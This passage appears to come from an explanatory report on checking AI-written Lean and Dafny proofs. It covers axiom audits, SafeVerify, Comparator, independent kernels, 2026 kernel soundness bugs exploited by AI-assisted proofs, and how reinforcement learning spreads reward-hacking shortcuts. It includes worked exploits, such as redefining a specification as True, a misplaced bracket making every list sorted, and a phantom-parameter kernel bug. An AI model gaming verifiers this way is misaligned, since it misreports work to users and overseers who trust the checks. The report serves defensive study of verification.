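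*Misreporting* means describing a result incorrectly, even when the Lean code is sound. Saying that Lean had verified paper 194's proof of Lech's conjecture would be misreporting. So would presenting a proof of a special case as the general result. An alteration can also lead to misreporting. For example, the drifted theorem about the water tanks listed its assumptions openly, but its name still implied that it covered all four requirements.

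The written proof and the Lean code can also contain different proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen studied OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and found that the code does not correspond to the written proof. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, Lean's acceptance supports the answer but not the argument in the paper.

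Checking that a formal statement matches the informal one requires someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean. Xena gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the statement is false when a, b and c are all 0. An expert would notice this in two lines of code, but some statements depend on far more code. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, based on a library of AI-generated Lean code. According to Xena, around 5,600 lines of that library contain the definitions that give the theorem its meaning. Mathlib doesn't yet contain most of the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification, so there is no trusted version to compare them with. The post's author had not met anyone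 who claimed to have checked the library's definitions carefully.

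## Axiom audits and replay in an independent kernel

Comparing elaborated statements shows what a finished file claims, but not which assumptions its proof depends on. In Lean and Rocq, a finished proof is a term, so a tool can search it for assumptions and recheck it without reading the source.

### What `#print axioms` lists

Lean keeps an *environment*, a table of all the declarations it has accepted. When somebody runs `#print axioms sort_spec`, Lean does the following:

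1. It collects every name that occurs in the statement and proof term of `sort_spec`.
2. It looks up each of those names and collects the names in their types and bodies.
3. It repeats this until no new names turn up, then prints the ones that are axioms.

Because the search follows names and not files, it finds the `sorry` behind `sort_perm` that every source filter missed.

Many sound proofs list some or all of Lean's three standard axioms, which in simplified form read:

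```lean
axiom propext          : (a ↔ b) → a = b
axiom Quot.sound       : r a b → Quot.mk r a = Quot.mk r b
axiom Classical.choice : Nonempty α → α
```

`propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` applies to types in which related things count as equal. For example, Mathlib defines a multiset as a list whose order doesn't matter, and this axiom turns "`sort a` is a rearrangement of `a`" into an equality of multisets, the form the Dafny version used. `Classical.choice` supplies an unspecified member of any nonempty type.

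The Lean manual calls all three benign, and for mathematics they are. For programs, `Classical.choice` leaves a gap. Suppose a model proves a lemma `exists_sorted`, which states that every list has an ordered rearrangement, and then writes:

```lean
noncomputable def sort (a : List Int) : List Int :=
  Classical.choose (exists_sorted a)
```

This `sort` provably meets the full specification, and its proof uses only standard axioms. But Lean can't compile it, because the definition gives no method for finding the list. The definition is marked `noncomputable` in the source, so a source filter can catch it.

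Any other name in the list needs an explanation. `sorryAx` marks an unfinished proof, and `Lean.trustCompiler` marks native evaluation. Anything else is an axiom that somebody declared, and a person has to read it, because the audit prints `libMax_mem` without indicating that it is contradictory. The audit also doesn't list a theorem's own hypotheses, so it doesn't show the impossible premise of `mathd_algebra_275`.

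An automated check should accept only the three standard axiom names rather than search for known bad ones, because even a single shortcut can appear under different names. For native evaluation, the manual gives `Lean.trustCompiler`, while the documentation of the comparison tool SafeVerify gives `ofReduceBool`.

### Rocq, Isabelle and the tools without a proof term

Rocq's command `Print Assumptions` does the same kind of search, and its output includes definitions accepted while a check was disabled. Rocq also has a standalone checker, `rocqchk` (formerly `coqchk`), which rechecks compiled libraries in a separate process. It can print a summary of the axioms in those libraries, a longer list than the axioms one theorem depends on.

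Isabelle's `thm_oracles` command lists the oracles that a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly, so it exposes a `sorry` in an imported theory. An axiom that a user adds with `axiomatization` is not an oracle, so a reviewer has to look for it separately. Isabelle normally discards the steps of a proof once its kernel has carried them out. A second checker can therefore replay the proof only if the user tells Isabelle to record full proofs.

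Dafny and Verus have no comparable audit, because they keep the solver's answer but no derivation of it. Rerunning the tool repeats the same translation with the same solver. Even if the solver logged every step, the log would only justify the formula, and users would still have to trust that the formula matches the code.

Building the verifier inside a proof assistant would close this gap, since the kernel could then check a proof term for every verification condition. In its slides, Lean (2026) names three such tools: Aeneas for Rust, the Dafny-style Velvet, and `mvcgen`. It concedes that generating verification conditions this way has not scaled so far in Rocq or Lean.

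### Replay with lean4checker

`#print axioms` runs inside Lean, after the author's code has run. Lean files can contain *metaprograms*, which execute while Lean processes the file and can change how Lean behaves. *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025) lists several exploits, including metaprograms that add fake theorems to the environment and a bug that made `#print axioms` report no axioms for a proof that used some.

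Lean stores the declarations of each compiled file in an `.olean` file. The program lean4checker reads them in a new process and replays them through the kernel, which rejects invalid proofs even if a metaprogram inserted the theorem or the author switched off the original kernel check. With `--fresh`, lean4checker also replays everything the file imports. It doesn't replace the axiom audit, because the kernel accepts axioms, including `sorryAx`.

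lean4checker also has no information about which theorem the user wanted. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives an example that amounts to this:

```lean
local instance : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

The first line makes `+` mean multiplication, so the theorem is true. It passes the build, lean4checker and `#print axioms`, and Lean still displays it as `1 + 0 = 0`. lean4checker also doesn't require the theorem to be present. DeepSeek's prover had found a bug that kept a theorem out of the environment, and Rute points out that replay alone would not have exposed it.

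### SafeVerify and its stubs

SafeVerify compares two compiled files, a *target* with the user's statements and a *submission* with the model's proofs. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the tool replays both files through the kernel. It then checks that every declaration in the target appears in the submission with the same name, kind and type, and it allows only the three standard axioms. Definitions must also keep their bodies, unless the target's version depends on `sorry`, which marks a stub for the model to fill in.

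That exception is broader than it looks. Suppose the target contains this:

```lean
def sort (a : List Int) : List Int := sorry

def SortCorrect : Prop :=
  ∀ a, Sorted (sort a) ∧ (sort a).Perm a

theorem sort_correct : SortCorrect := sorry
```

The user meant the model to fill in only `sort` and the proof. But `SortCorrect` mentions `sort`, so it depends on `sorry` too, and SafeVerify lets the submission change its body. A model can write `def SortCorrect : Prop := True` and prove the theorem in one word. SafeVerify's documentation describes this problem and suggests a fix, which here means defining `SortCorrect` for an arbitrary function `f`. The definition then no longer depends on the stub, so the submission can't change its body.

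SafeVerify doesn't replay imported files or check for `implemented_by` or `extern`. It also starts from compiled files, so it can't protect against harmful code that runs during compilation.

### Comparator

Comparator assumes that the submitted file may be, in the words of its developer Henrik Böving, "arbitrarily evil". The user supplies a *challenge* file with the statements, a list of theorems to check, and a list of permitted axioms. The model supplies a *solution* file. Reservoir's *Comparator* describes the procedure, which comes down to five steps:

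1. Comparator builds the challenge in a sandbox, which limits what the code can change, and exports the result as data.
2. It builds and exports the solution in the same way.
3. It checks that every declaration used in the listed statements, directly or indirectly, is the same in both exports.
4. It checks that the proofs use only permitted axioms.
5. It replays the whole solution, including the libraries it imports, through Lean's kernel.

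The export step exists because an `.olean` file is mostly a block of memory with pointers in it. A program that loads one follows those pointers without checking them, so a forged file might take control of the checker. Comparator therefore has a separate sandboxed process load the file and pass on only the exported data.

For `Sort`, the user would also list `sort` as a *definition hole*, whose name and type must match but whose body the solver writes. `SortCorrect` is not on that list, so the trick that works on SafeVerify fails here. Holes can still be abused. In an example from Comparator's documentation, a challenge asks for a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The intended answer is `True` or `False`, but a solution can fill the hole with the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence by reflexivity. The documentation therefore requires a further check, possibly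 by a person, of whatever fills a hole. With the full specification of `sort`, that check mainly covers whether the program runs at all and how fast.

Comparator's guarantee holds only if nobody has compiled the solution on the same machine beforehand, because the solution's code could have altered the challenge. This condition is easy to break by accident. Opening a Lean file in an editor can run code, so a user who opens the model's file first loses the guarantee. The challenge file must also be trustworthy. Rute wanted to extract challenges automatically from long AI-written proofs, but Böving called this an easy trap, since the challenge would then come from the untrusted file it was meant to check. Rute's alternative was to restate the theorem independently and use the existing proof to prove the new statement.

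| Shortcut | `#print axioms` | lean4checker `--fresh` | SafeVerify | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sorry` in an imported lemma | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Custom axiom | Listed by name | Missed | Caught | Caught unless permitted |
| `native_decide` | Listed by name | Cannot recheck it | Caught | Caught unless permitted |
| Theorem added without a kernel check | Missed | Caught | Caught, except in imports | Caught |
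| Local instance that changes the statement | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Wrong replacement through `implemented_by` | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Harmful code during the build | Missed | Missed | Missed | Contained by the sandbox |
| Wrong definition in the user's own file | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

These precautions take time. In October 2025, Böving reported that Comparator needed 20 seconds on one core to check a recent proof that used Mathlib. That is fine for a final check, but he guessed that training a model would need results within about a second. Jannis Limperg noted in the same thread that expensive graphics processors sit idle during each check.

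Böving described a shortcut that skips rechecking a trusted library by treating its theorems as permitted axioms. He didn't want it in the official tool, because "it passed Comparator" would then have more than one meaning. Another user asked for the same reason that any fast version get a different name.

### Five kernels in Lean 4.35

Replaying a proof through the official kernel repeats any mistake in that kernel. Comparator can also run nanoda, a kernel written in Rust, so that a false proof has to pass both. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced a broader version of this approach for Lean 4.35 in October 2026, after AI agents had been very effective at finding flaws in the official kernel.

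The new command `lake check` exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox with `leanchecker`, the official kernel without the code that usually surrounds it. Users can turn off the sandbox with `--inadvisably-no-sandbox`. `lake check --paranoid` also runs four more kernels and a build of the official kernel that aborts if its memory becomes corrupted, instead of possibly giving a wrong answer. According to de Moura, `lake check` rechecks proofs but doesn't compare them with a challenge, so it complements Comparator.

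| Additional kernel | Language | Reason to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| nanoda | Rust | Separately written |
| lean4lean | Lean | Follows the official C++ kernel closely, with a correctness proof in progress |
| con-leche | Lean | Proved consistent, relative to set theory |
| con-ron | Rust | Proved to follow con-leche's algorithm |

In 2019, Mario Carneiro proved that the logic Lean used at the time is consistent if standard set theory, extended with certain very large sets, is consistent. The proof covered the logic but not the program that implements it. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which describes the checker Carneiro wrote in Lean, reports that the proof no longer applies directly to Lean 4, mainly because of two additions to the logic.

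con-leche has a proof about the checking program itself. The theorem is that every environment con-leche accepts has a *model* in set theory. Roughly, a model assigns a set to each type and a member of that set to each term of the type. `False` corresponds to the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, the model would need a member of the empty set, so con-leche can't accept one.

This argument makes assumptions of its own:

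- The set theory is consistent. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency.
- The official kernel was right to accept the consistency proof. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote both con-leche and the proof, under what de Moura calls heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), which develops Lean.
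- Lean's compiler and run-time system carry out the algorithm as written.

The second assumption looks circular, since con-leche exists partly because the official kernel had bugs. Other kernels can reduce this worry by checking con-leche's code. The Lean Kernel Arena, a site that tests kernels, includes con-leche among its test projects. Kiota, a Rust kernel written from scratch, accepts con-leche, according to the Arena's *Checker "kiota"*.

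con-ron addresses the third assumption. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used Aeneas, which turns Rust code into Lean functions, to prove that the translation refines con-leche's checking algorithm. If con-leche's proof is sound, a remaining bug most likely lies in Lean's compiler or run-time system, for example in its code for very large integers. The Rust compiler is very unlikely to have the same bug, so a proof that passes both kernels is well protected. But con-ron inherits con-leche's consistency proof, so the two don't give independent evidence that this proof is right.

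For kernels without such a proof, confidence comes from testing. The Lean Kernel Arena measures *completeness*, the share of valid proofs that a kernel accepts, and *soundness*, the share of invalid ones that it rejects. Its page *Checker "sonanoda"* lists scores of 100 out of 102 for completeness and 49 out of 49 for soundness for an experimental variant of nanoda. The perfect soundness score covers only attacks that somebody had already thought of. Sonanoda began as a copy of nanoda, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between nanoda and a kernel that shares no code with it.

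### Seventeen million lines

Replay time depends on more than a proof's length. *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*, from a university course, gives the example of a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 by `decide`, where the term is tiny and the work happens when the kernel evaluates it. The checker's implementation also matters a great deal. con-leche checks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds with eight threads, according to de Moura, while the Arena lists 36.8 minutes for kiota.

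AI-written projects are now larger than Mathlib. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has over 13 million lines. When the Xena blogger tried to build it, his machine quickly ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura mentions another project with over 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of more than a billion. He says that external kernels can't currently handle developments of this size and would need a more compact export format and a way to recheck only what has changed.

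The whole procedure was tested in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Claude, as a Lean library. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function closely connected with the prime numbers. There was no conventional paper for referees to read. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), the library has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files.

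A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared the proof correct in a joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints. They gave four reasons:

- The statement is right. Mathlib already contained a definition of `RiemannHypothesis`, which experts had vetted.
- The library compiles. Dozens of people built it and obtained the same export.
- The library proves that statement. Volunteers added a file that imports only Mathlib and isolates the hypothesis. Comparator and con-leche's own comparison mode both found that the library's theorem matches it exactly.
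- The proof is valid. The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several third-party checkers accepted the export, which can't execute any code hidden in the source.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a record of his own checks. The five main theorems use only the three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the export is more than 61.5 billion bytes and that a rebuild on an isolated machine matched every byte.

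| Checker | Result on the full proof |
|---|---|
| con-leche | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| nanoda | Accepted in 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| lean4lean | Accepted all 175,187 modules, five of them only after Sutherland raised a step limit |
| Official kernel | Accepted every module separately; two further runs were unfinished on 22 November |

The checkers don't all offer the same assurance. The joint statement claims a formal guarantee against false proofs only for con-leche and con-ron, though ENTER.CO attributes one to nanoda as well as con-leche. nanoda's acceptance counts because somebody else wrote that checker in another language. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another.

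None of this required anyone to understand the proof. The mathematician Daniel Litt called it "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understands it yet. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians.

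### A wrong definition that passes every check

The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case, because a trusted library already contained the statement. Most specifications of programs are new. Suppose a user writes this challenge:

```lean
def Sorted (l : List Int) : Prop :=
  (∀ i j : Fin l.length, i < j) →
    ∀ i j : Fin l.length, l[i] ≤ l[j]

def sort (a : List Int) : List Int := sorry

theorem sort_spec (a : List Int) :
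    Sorted (sort a) ∧ (sort a).Perm a := sorry
```

`Fin l.length` is the type of valid positions in `l`. The user meant "for all positions i and j, if i comes before j, then `l[i]` is at most `l[j]`". But the brackets close too early, and the definition reads "if every position comes before every position, then all of this holds". No position comes before itself, so the premise is false for every list with an element in it. For the empty list there is nothing to compare. Every list is therefore `Sorted`, and a model can submit this:

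```lean
def sort (a : List Int) : List Int := a

theorem sort_spec (a : List Int) :
    Sorted (sort a) ∧ (sort a).Perm a :=
  ⟨fun h i _ => absurd (h i i) (Nat.lt_irrefl i.val),
   List.Perm.refl a⟩
```

The proof uses the same position for both indices in the premise, which gives the contradiction `i < i`, and derives the rest from it. `#print axioms` lists no axioms beyond the permitted three, and lean4checker replays the proof without error. SafeVerify and Comparator confirm that `Sorted` and the statement are exactly as the user wrote them. With `lake check --paranoid`, all the other kernels also accept the proof, including the two with consistency proofs. These results are all correct, even though `sort [2, 1]` returns `[2, 1]`.

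The user could have found the mistake before sending out the challenge by trying to prove `¬ Sorted [2, 1]`. The proof is easy with the intended definition but impossible with this one. When mathematicians can't try a definition on small examples, they use a similar test and derive known consequences from it. HeadTopics reports that Sutherland checked whether Alpöge's proof also yields other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The test gets harder as the number of definitions grows. Xena describes a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Clay problem, that needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

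Xena also remarks that the best evidence that Axiom's formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. This is a reasonable argument against errors that make the statement false, because a sound kernel would not accept a proof of a false statement. But a misplaced bracket in `Sorted` makes the theorem easier to prove, so a successful proof is no evidence that the bracket is in the right place.

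## Errors in the proof checker itself

With the misplaced bracket, the definition was wrong, but every kernel checked the proof correctly. A kernel can also accept a false theorem about a correct definition. Suppose `Sorted` is defined correctly, the proof of `sort_spec` adds no axiom, and `sort` still returns its input unchanged. The theorem is then false, because `[2, 1]` is not ordered, so a kernel that accepts it has a *soundness bug*. People usually demonstrate such a bug by proving `False`, from which every other statement follows.

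### Logic, kernel and elaborator

The most serious faults are in the logic, the rules that the kernel is supposed to enforce. In 1971, Per Martin-Löf proposed a type theory in which the type of all types was a member of itself, and Jean-Yves Girard showed that this makes a contradiction provable. Any kernel that followed these rules correctly would accept the proof, so checking it with more kernels would not help. The only repair is to change the rules, and some existing theorems may then no longer be provable.

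The rules can also be sound while the program that enforces them has a bug, such as a missing check. A second kernel can help in this case, because its programmer may have implemented that check correctly.

A defect in the elaborator is less serious, because a correct kernel rejects any bad term the elaborator produces. It can still mislead people, as with the bug that let DeepSeek's prover keep a theorem out of Lean's environment. The Rocq forum thread *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?* mentions one exception to the kernel's protection. Users can corrupt Rocq's memory, and then nothing is guaranteed.

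*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) presents a false proof that relies on a fault in the compiled code of one of Lean's string functions, not in the kernel. An axiom audit exposes the false proof.

### The disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which states that the `hail` method from the Dafny tutorial always terminates. The disproof was produced with AI assistance and contained no `sorry`. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, recounts what followed. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of `False` and reported the bug. The small proof was conclusive because a proof of `False` without added axioms can only come from a fault. The original disproof was not, since nobody knows whether the Collatz conjecture is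 true. Lean's developers posted a fix one hour after the report, and a patch release is dated the same day.

The bug was in how Lean's kernel handled *nested inductive types*. An inductive type is a data type defined by the ways of building its members. It is nested if its members can contain other members wrapped in another type, as when each node of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel processes a nested type by generating an auxiliary type. If the outer type had a *phantom* parameter, which none of its fields mention, the auxiliary type omitted that parameter, so the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. An ill-typed expression there could lead to a proof of `False`. De Moura emphasises that this was an implementation bug and not a flaw in Lean's theory.

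An ordinary Lean file could not trigger the bug, because the elaborator, which is untrusted, does check those expressions. The exploit needed a metaprogram that sent the declaration straight to the kernel, which is trusted but lacked the check. Some people therefore suggested restricting metaprogramming. De Moura rejects this because an attacker could also bypass the elaborator by writing the compiled file directly or altering memory, so the kernel has to reject bad declarations without relying on the elaborator.

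According to the release notes for version 4.32.2 (Lean, 2026), Comparator offered no protection when it ran only the official kernel, because the malformed declaration survives the export and the same kernel accepts it again in a clean process. A soundness bug fixed six days earlier, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, was much less dangerous because it worked only if the hostile code ran in the same process as the kernel. According to the notes for version 4.32.1 (Lean, 2026), such code could already make the system accept bad proofs in more direct ways, and the bug did not affect Comparator.

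### Why nanoda accepted it as well

Kumar's disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the separately written Rust kernel. nanoda did check the phantom parameters, but an unrelated bug kept it from verifying the type name in a *projection*, an expression that picks one field out of a structure. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and nanoda had a fix for it, a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's proof passed both kernels because the position that the official kernel never inspected contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted.

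Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find the bug had recently become available.

lean4lean, the kernel that Carneiro wrote in Lean, had the official kernel's bug, because its treatment of inductive types is a port of the official code. Carneiro's correctness proof for lean4lean did not yet cover inductive types. De Moura says that completing that part would have exposed the bug.

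### The August bug hunt

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search the kernel with a model specialised in cybersecurity. De Moura links to six resulting fixes and reports that nanoda caught all of the mistakes. In the notes for version 4.33.0, Lean (2026) classifies three of the six as soundness bugs, one as possibly a soundness bug, and two as not known to be soundness bugs. Only one of the six could have affected a user of Comparator, and only if that user ran no external checker.

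The next round went less well for nanoda. Version 4.33.1 came out on 21 August, and de Moura published a second postmortem, on the bug hunt, three days later. In the notes for that version, Lean (2026) describes two more soundness bugs in the kernel's logic-checking code:

- The kernel's verdict on whether two terms were equal could depend on which comparisons it had made earlier. Selsam reported this one using OpenAI's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then produced two distinct exploits. nanoda rejected both.
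- The kernel could misjudge whether a term was a proposition. nanoda accepted the resulting false proof too, even though someone else had written it in another language. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean does not have this bug.

The second bug needed a second fix, because another file in the official kernel contained a copy of the faulty code.

The software that the kernel runs on also had faults, which a review of the kernel's own source would not have revealed. Lean's run-time system counts the references to each object in memory, and this count could overflow on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. The resulting memory corruption could be used to prove `False`. Older versions of GMP, the library that Lean uses for very large integers, could also produce wrong results in rare cases.

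Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz case, notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants besides Lean. The inconsistency that Tomb and Joshi found in Dafny was in its background axioms, so it was more like a flaw in the logic than a bug in a kernel. A second solver would have received the same axioms and accepted the same false conclusions.

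### How much a second checker adds

Suppose one checker wrongly accepts a false proof with probability p, and another does so with probability q. If their faults are unrelated, both accept it with probability pq. With p and q both one in a thousand, that is one in a million. The general formula is:

```
P(both fail) = p × P(second fails, given that the first fails)
```

The last factor equals q only when the faults are unrelated. If the second checker wrongly accepts one in ten of the proofs that the first wrongly accepts, the result is one in ten thousand, a hundred times worse than with unrelated faults. If the second checker is a direct copy of the first, the factor is 1, and running it catches no additional errors.

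The 2026 bugs show how much depends on what the checkers share:

| Fault in the official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked phantom parameters | Did not share it | Shared it, through ported code |
| Misjudged propositions | Accepted the same false proof | Probably unaffected |
| Overflowing reference count | Unaffected, because it doesn't use Lean's run-time system | Written in Lean, so it depends on that system |

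Neither kernel is the better second checker in every row. nanoda shares no run-time system with the official kernel, but it still accepted one of the false proofs that the official kernel had accepted. Separate authorship therefore makes unrelated faults more likely but doesn't guarantee them, since two programmers may follow the same reference implementation or make mistakes in the same difficult part of the theory.

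Comparing checkers is useful even when nobody is attacking them. According to Lean's June 2026 slides, disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. But the comparison gives no warning when both kernels accept a false proof, as nanoda and the official kernel did with the one about propositions.

A prover that adapts to the checkers is a bigger problem for the calculation than shared code. The figures p and q apply to false proofs that arrive more or less at random, such as from people's honest mistakes, but a model that searches for an exploit chooses which proof to submit. In Kumar's case the two bugs were unrelated, as the formula pq requires, and one proof still passed both checkers.

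Against a sufficiently capable prover, a checker is vulnerable if it contains any bug the prover can exploit, however rarely it would fail on a random proof. If each of two checkers has such a bug with probability one half, independently, both are vulnerable with probability one quarter. The chance of a false success is at most one quarter, because both checkers must accept the whole proof, and a step that exploits a bug in one will often be rejected by the other. The phantom-parameter bug was particularly easy to combine with another bug, because the official kernel didn't check one position, and an attacker could fill it with whatever the other checker would accept.

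Repeated attempts and feedback help a model exploit bugs in the proof checker, just as they help it evade a source filter. Keeping a second kernel out of the training loop would prevent the model from getting feedback from it, but the model could still study the kernel's public source code.

De Moura concludes from the Collatz case that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the exploit required two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both kernels. Updating matters more here than it would for honest proofs, because once someone has reported a bug publicly, a model can exploit it against any user who hasn't updated, without having to discover it. Comparator's public website now runs nanoda by default, and the developers track new versions of nanoda daily.

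The alternative to adding more checkers is to prove one correct, as with con-leche. *Candle* (2025) presents a clone of the proof assistant HOL Light, with a machine-checked theorem that every fact the program exports is valid in higher-order logic. The proof covers the compiler and the machine code that runs, whereas con-leche's proof covers only the algorithm. However, Candle can't simply recheck a Lean proof, because it implements a different logic from Lean's.

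A correctness proof also has to be updated when the program changes. Arthur Adjedj is reworking Lean's official kernel, and Breitner makes the same changes to con-leche and updates its proof each time. If a change made the rules inconsistent, the consistency proof should fail.

### A bet on what experts will miss

The remaining defence is people. Max von Hippel, who works on formal methods and security, and Thomas, who writes and reviews metaprograms for the Mathlib Initiative, disagree about how well it will hold. In September 2026 they bet $256, which the loser will pay to a charity of the winner's choice. Von Hippel wins if all of the following happens:

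- Within one year, someone posts or publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend some time looking at it and discussing it, for example because it claims a significant result.
- Despite that attention, it takes at least 48 hours to discover that the proof is flawed, either because it is subtly misspecified or because it exploits a subtle bug or vulnerability in Lean, broadly construed.

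Both sides of the bet expect further soundness bugs and expect models to exploit them. They disagree about whether the result will get past experts.

Von Hippel's best argument is about the incentives of AI companies, which want automatically marked tasks for reinforcement learning. He regards interactive theorem proving as the best domain for such tasks. Models trained this way regularly learn to cheat, and he sees no reason why Lean should be an exception. He also doubts that reviewers will catch everything, because code can be very hard to interpret by eye and a bug can be hidden almost arbitrarily well. He speculates that OpenAI's models may have come across some of the reported kernel bugs while cheating during training, but de Moura describes Selsam's work as deliberate help with finding bugs.

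Thomas replies that an exploit has to pass every kind of inspection, not only the kernel's check. An expert can load the terms from Comparator's export into a fresh Lean process, without running any of the author's code, and write new tools to inspect them. Such an inspection easily exposes the malformed type in the Collatz disproof. If someone writes the type back out as ordinary source code, the elaborator reports an error before it reaches the kernel. The commands that alter Lean's behaviour are also distinctive, so a text search often finds them.

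This argument is persuasive for kernel exploits in proofs of moderate size. Experts were not necessarily fooled for the three days between Kumar's publication and the bug report. Von Hippel accepts that anyone who reviewed the disproof, including Claude, could tell it was cheating.

Thomas admits that his argument is weaker against a small exploit inside a very large proof, which worries him because models can produce a hundred million lines of code. He also says that his analysis has little to offer on misleading definitions, and these may decide the bet. Inspecting the terms shows what a definition contains, but someone still has to notice that it is the wrong definition. The bet counts subtle misspecification, so von Hippel could win without any fault in Lean. An error seems more likely to last 48 hours in the definitions behind Axiom's classification of finite simple groups than in the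 kernel.

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis already satisfies the other conditions, so von Hippel would win if someone found a flaw in it now, more than 48 hours after publication. Nobody has reported one. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* quotes Sutherland telling Scientific American that the chance of anything odd is "approximately zero". His confidence seems reasonable after so many separate checks of both the proof and the statement.

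The bet is an imperfect measure of the danger because it counts only flaws that somebody eventually discovers. If a false proof fooled everyone permanently, Thomas would win.

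## What training against a verifier teaches a model

Von Hippel expects models to cheat at proofs because AI companies train them using rewards from a proof checker. The formula for updating a model from these rewards shows how a shortcut the model finds once by chance can become one it uses regularly.

### How one accepted shortcut spreads

All the training runs below use *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) or a variant of it. The algorithm repeats four steps:

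1. The model writes several attempts at the same task, say eight.
2. The checker gives each attempt a reward, in the simplest case 1 if it accepts the attempt and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's *advantage*.
4. It adjusts the model so that every token (a word or part of a word) in an attempt with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every token in an attempt with a negative advantage becomes less likely.

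Suppose the task is `Sort`. Seven honest attempts fail, and the eighth passes through a shortcut that the checker misses:

```
mean reward          1/8 = 0.125
standard deviation   0.3307
the shortcut         (1 - 0.125) / 0.3307 = +2.65
each failure         (0 - 0.125) / 0.3307 = -0.38
```

A real proof in place of the shortcut would also get +2.65. The calculation uses only the rewards, so it can't distinguish the two.

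| Rewards in a group of eight | Shortcut | Real proof | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut 1, seven failures 0 | +2.65 | – | −0.38 |
| Shortcut detected and scored 0, seven failures 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Shortcut detected and scored −0.5, seven failures 0 | −2.65 | – | +0.38 |
| Shortcut 1, real proof 1, six failures 0 | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Shortcut detected and scored −0.5, real proof 1, six failures 0 | −1.44 | +2.40 | −0.16 |

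If everything else in the group failed, giving a detected shortcut no reward doesn't discourage it, because all eight rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. In such a group, the shortcut has to score lower than an honest failure to become less likely. When the other seven rewards are equal, the size of the penalty makes no difference because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Any lower score, including −5, gives an advantage of −2.65.

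As an undetected shortcut spreads, training penalizes honest failures more heavily. When seven of the eight attempts use the shortcut, each gets an advantage of +0.38, and the one honest failure gets −2.65. When all eight use it, the advantages are zero, so the reward does not steer the model away from it.

### Constants and leaked answers

Max Tan's MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (May 2026), describes a training run in which the model learned shortcuts. Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 618 Dafny tasks and tested it on 265 others, all derived from ordinary programming exercises. Each prompt contained an English description, a formal specification and an empty method body.

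An attempt earned 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. A script also compared the preconditions and postconditions with the originals and searched for escape hatches such as `assume false`. Attempts that failed this check earned 0.

The mean reward on the test tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 after 430 training steps. Tan's abstract gives this as a rise in "verified reward" from 2.2% to 58.1%, which is easy to misread as a pass rate. Since a program could earn 0.1 just by compiling, a mean of 0.581 implies that between 53% and 58% of the programs verified. That would still be a large improvement if the programs matched their descriptions.

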